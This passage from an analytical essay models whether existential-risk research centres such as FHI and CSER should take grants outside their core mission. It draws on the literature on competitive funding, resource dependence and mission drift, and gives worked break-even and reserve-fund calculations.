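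The study cannot show that competition caused these differences, since researchers with more original ideas may have been more likely to apply. If competition did cause them, existential-risk centres have reason to worry, because most of their researchers were junior and for years their subject had little standing among academics. Bostrom after *Superintelligence*, or Rees at Cambridge, might have won a competitive grant for an unusual idea, but a postdoc with the same idea would probably have needed the centre's own money.

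Other evidence on competition is less favourable. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) summarises research suggesting that scientists in competitive funding systems publish more papers but in less prominent journals, avoid risky projects, and fit their plans to funding programmes. A new institute has good reasons of its own to publish quickly, so FHI's rapid early publishing may not be an effect of competition.

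In the published version of *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers finds that grant competitions on set topics also seem to attract more productive scientists, whose work may be worth more than the extra cost. A donor could use such a competition to interest established biologists or computer scientists in existential risk. This would help a centre most if the newcomers joined it or worked with its staff. If they stayed in their own departments, the field might benefit while the centre faced stronger competition for the next grant.

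Writing a proposal can improve the research. A mathematician interviewed by Franssen and colleagues had a proposal rejected in 2000. She put the problem aside for two years, then spent a year on it and found good evidence that her method would work. Her second application won funding, and a reviewer expected the work to become a landmark in its field. She could wait because she was a professor, whereas a researcher on one of FHI's two-year contracts would have had to find another job before the second application was ready.

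## Models of when a grant outside the core mission is worth taking

A centre that applies for money to study a mainstream risk gives up research time now for a chance to employ more researchers later. No centre has published figures for both the time given up and the researchers gained. Models can show which of these figures matter most, but they cannot supply them.

### Depending on a funder

Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) set out resource dependence theory, which holds that organisations adapt to the demands of whoever controls what they need. Davis and Cobb (2009) explain in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a supplier's power depends on how much an organisation values the resource and whether the organisation could get it elsewhere. A donor who pays half of a centre's budget has little power over it if two others would willingly take the donor's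 place. An office that must approve every employment contract has a great deal of power over the centre even if it gives no money.

Pfeffer and Salancik tested the idea on Israeli managers, who said how much profit they would give up to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. Managers whose firms sold more to the government said they would give up more. Similarly, American defence contractors that depended heavily on the government replied more favourably to women looking for work, at a time when the law required contractors to recruit them. These are only correlations, and a firm that already sympathises with the government may find it easier to win its business.

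Davis and Cobb rank an organisation's defences against dependence on a supplier by how much independence it gives up with each one. It gives up the least by keeping several suppliers, more by forming associations or joint ventures, more again by giving the supplier a board seat, and the most by merging. CSER's board of Cambridge professors worked somewhat like the board seat, winning the centre support but taking away some of its manager's freedom. FHI had several funders by 2017, but they could not protect it from the university faculty it belonged to.

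### Mission drift and cross-subsidy

Mission drift is the diversion of an organisation's money and work away from its formal goals. Tremblay-Boire (2014), in the draft paper *Change Can Be Good*, divides it into two kinds. In programmatic drift, which is more likely when an organisation relies on one or two funders, it takes on projects that do not fit its mission. In administrative drift, which is more likely with many funders, fundraising and reporting crowd out the projects that do fit. This extra administrative work is especially burdensome for a centre with few core staff.

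Organisations can refuse funders' attempts to change their work. In Tremblay-Boire's pilot survey of 52 Canadian charities, 15 said that a funder had tried to impose or change an activity, but only three said they had complied, though some may have been reluctant to admit it. Of the 22 charities that found money harder to get than five years earlier, 14 at least sometimes had trouble balancing funding with their mission, compared with seven of the other 22.

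Work outside the mission can also be deliberate. James (1982), in *How nonprofits grow*, argued that nonprofits typically take on activities they do not value in order to pay for those they do. Economists call this cross-subsidy, and it is hard to distinguish from mission drift. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On mission drift in microfinance institutions*, modelled lenders whose mission is to make small loans to poor people. Researchers often treat a rise in the average loan as a sign that a lender has abandoned the poor, but the lender may be serving richer clients to pay for more small loans. The insurance papers on FHI's publication list could likewise reflect either cross-subsidy or drift.

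There is also evidence that funding matters less than the theory implies. *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) followed 155 nonprofits in Minneapolis and St Paul through the 1980s and into the early 1990s. The missions of the organisations they worked with predicted changes in the nonprofits' mission statements, but dependence on donations and the share of public money did not. However, the study compared broad types of income, not the conditions attached to grants, and staff can change what they work on without anyone rewriting the mission statement.

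### How competition uses up a grant

Applying for a grant has a cost even if the project fits the mission perfectly. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a funding round as a contest in which researchers pay to enter with their time. Each researcher has a project of value *v* and chooses how much effort to put into the proposal. Winning also brings a private reward, *v*₀, such as prestige or promotion. The researcher tries to maximise

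(*v*₀ + *v*) × chance of winning − (1 − *k*) × cost of the proposal,

where the cost is the research the applicant could have done instead, and *k* is the share of it that the applicant recovers because writing the proposal improves the project.

Suppose there are three grants, reviewers judge proposals perfectly, and the fourth-best project is almost as good as the third. The researcher with the fourth-best project would be willing to put in effort worth nearly as much as a grant to win one. To win, the researcher with the third-best project must therefore write a proposal so strong that matching it isn't worthwhile, and this effort cancels out almost all of the grant's value. Researchers with better projects keep more of the value because good ideas are easier to write up.

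The table applies Gross and Bergstrom's formula for perfect reviewers to their main set of example values. In the last column, prestige is worth a quarter as much as the best possible project.

| Share of researchers who win | Research value lost to applications, no prestige | Research value lost, with prestige |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 58% | 87% |
| 15% | 78% | 105% |
| 1% | 95% | 120% |

Above 100%, the competition prevents more research than it funds. Gross and Bergstrom chose their values for illustration, so the exact percentages mean little. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces the waste when grants are scarce, because researchers gain less from polishing a proposal if reviewers cannot tell good from excellent. But the main result, that competition uses up much of the grants' value when very few researchers can win, does not depend on the example.

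Australia's experience fits the model. In 2014 its main medical research funder halved the length of one of its application forms, but researchers spent more time on their applications. Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery instead. If 45% of researchers qualify for a draw and only 15% receive money, the percentage lost is the same as if 45% had won grants. However, the average winning project is worse.

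In the model's contest, prestige also makes every applicant work harder without changing who wins. If several centres want the same prestigious grant, the extra work of competing for it may offset much of the prestige's value. A company that negotiates with only one centre avoids this problem, though its contract may bring less academic prestige.

### A break-even formula

A simple formula can combine these costs and benefits from the centre's point of view. The values below are hypothetical. All quantities except *p* and *f* are in researcher-years (one researcher's work for one year).

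| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of winning | varies |
| *n* | Research time the grant pays for | 6 |
| *f* | Share of that time free for core research | 0.3 |
| *m* | Core staff time the grant diverts | 0.6 |
| *s* | Value of the prestige and new audience | 0 or 0.8 |
| *a* | Time spent applying | 0.4 |

The expected net gain is

*p*(*fn* + *s* − *m*) − *a*.

The application time is outside the brackets because the centre spends it whether or not it wins the grant. *Reforming competitive global public health funding* (2026) similarly argues that health organisations' proposals take up scarce senior staff time and can rarely be reused if they fail.

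In the example, six researcher-years at 30% give 1.8 years of core research. Managing the grant takes 0.6, leaving 1.2. If prestige is worth nothing, the centre breaks even when 1.2*p* equals 0.4, so it needs a one-in-three chance of winning. If prestige is worth 0.8 researcher-years, a win brings 2.0 and the centre breaks even with a one-in-five chance.

The next table gives the chance of winning that a centre needs as *f* and *s* change.

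| Time free for core research | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.4 | *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | never worthwhile | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 67% | 40% | 29% |
| 30% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 17% | 14% | 13% |

Prestige makes little difference when half of the researchers' time is free, but when only a tenth is free, the grant isn't worth applying for without it. The further a grant is from a centre's core mission, the more the argument for taking it depends on *s*, which nobody has measured.

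Even a small value of *s* can change which grant a centre should pursue. Suppose it has time for one application. A grant for core research, with all six years free, has a 10% chance of success, while a mainstream-risk grant with 30% free has a 40% chance. If neither brings prestige, the core grant is better, with an expected gain of 0.14 researcher-years against 0.08. The mainstream grant becomes better if it brings prestige worth more than 0.15 researcher-years, or about eight weeks of one person's time.

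An *s* of 0.8 is harder to justify than it may look. If a researcher-year costs £77,000, an *s* of 0.8 is worth about £62,000. If the benefit is a better chance of winning a later £1 million grant for core research, the mainstream project has to raise that chance by about six percentage points. There is no clear evidence that FHI's work for Amlin, which paid for roughly 12 researcher-years, had an effect that large. A centre could start to measure *s* by asking new funders and recruits how they first heard of it.

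A grant's effect on prestige could even be negative, as Bostrom feared that less relevant work put donors off. If *s* is −0.4, the centre in the example needs a 50% chance of winning the grant for applying to be worthwhile.

### When the example is too generous

The formula counts all the free time as a gain. This is right only if the centre could not otherwise have employed the researchers, which was probably true of FHI in 2013. If a centre moves existing staff from core research to the grant and cannot replace them, core research loses 70% of their time, or 4.2 researcher-years.

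The value of *f* may also be lower than the contract suggests, because researchers who have to learn a new subject may need longer to finish the funder's work. The insurance project, however, drew on things FHI's researchers already knew.

A year of one person's time may be worth much more than a year of another's. Open Philanthropy believed in 2017 that a substantial part of FHI's most important work came from Bostrom, so extra money might increase the institute's impact much less than proportionally. If a director writes the whole application, and a year of the director's time is worth three of anyone else's, the application takes the equivalent of 1.2 researcher-years instead of 0.4. Without prestige, the centre then breaks even only if it is certain to win.

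The formula applies to any centre, but the same application may take up a much larger share of a new centre's staff time. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh was about to work four days a week for CSER. An application that took 0.4 of a year would have used half the time he could give the centre in a year.

### The size of a reserve fund

A reserve fund makes it easier to turn down a poor grant, but a centre has to decide how much to keep in it.

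Suppose a centre has five researchers who cost £6,000 a month each, and each has an even chance of a six-month funding gap. Covering one gap costs £36,000. In the worst case, all five have gaps and the centre needs £180,000. The expected cost is half that, £90,000, which would pay for 15 months of one person's core research.

A reserve equal to the expected cost is not enough. It covers two and a half gaps, so if the gaps are independent, it runs out half the time. The risk also depends on how many grants pay for the five posts.

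| Reserve | Chance of covering every gap, five separate grants | Two grants, paying for three and two people | One grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| £90,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| £108,000 | 81% | 75% | 50% |
| £144,000 | 97% | 75% | 50% |
| £180,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The expected cost is the same in all three cases. But if a centre depends on one grant, a larger reserve adds no protection until the reserve can cover all five people, because they lose their funding together. In 2014, two projects supplied most of FHI's income, so its position was much closer to the last two columns than to the first.

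Centres could reduce the cost by sharing a reserve. If two such centres, each with five separate grants, kept £108,000 apiece, the chance that both could cover all their gaps would be 66%. If they pooled the £216,000, it would be 83%, because each centre could use money the other didn't need. Much of that advantage would disappear if both relied on the same donor, as FHI and GPI did.

### Costs and benefits outside the formula

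Researchers start looking for other work before a funding gap begins. Someone whose contract ends in December may accept another job in June, even if the centre later wins a new grant in September. A reserve prevents this only if the centre can promise in advance to use it. The formula also assumes that everyone stays for the whole grant, but a person who joined to study human extinction may leave rather than spend three years researching insurance.

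Researchers may also keep working on a grant's subject after the grant ends. They may still have papers to finish, and their new contacts will go on inviting them to conferences. If two researchers each spend a tenth of their time on the old subject for three more years, the centre loses 0.6 researcher-years, half of what it gained from winning the grant in the example without prestige. Koch and colleagues found that nonprofits' missions tend to follow those of their partners, which makes this a reasonable worry. But Jones (2007), in *The Multiple Sources of Mission Drift*, concluded that commercial ventures are only one cause of drift and not the most threatening, so a centre that refuses all industry money may still drift.

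An insurer's grant, however, does not take money away from other existential-risk groups. Suppose the core grant in the earlier comparison comes from a mission-aligned donor, and half of the research it pays for would otherwise have happened at another group. Applying for the core grant then loses the field 0.16 researcher-years on average, while applying for the mainstream grant still gains it 0.08, even without any prestige. This may be a better argument for Ó hÉigeartaigh's policy than the one about credibility. It is strongest when mission-aligned donors have little money to spare, as in 2013. After 2018, when FHI could not spend all that Open Philanthropy had offered it, taking an insurer's money instead would probably have helped other groups much less.
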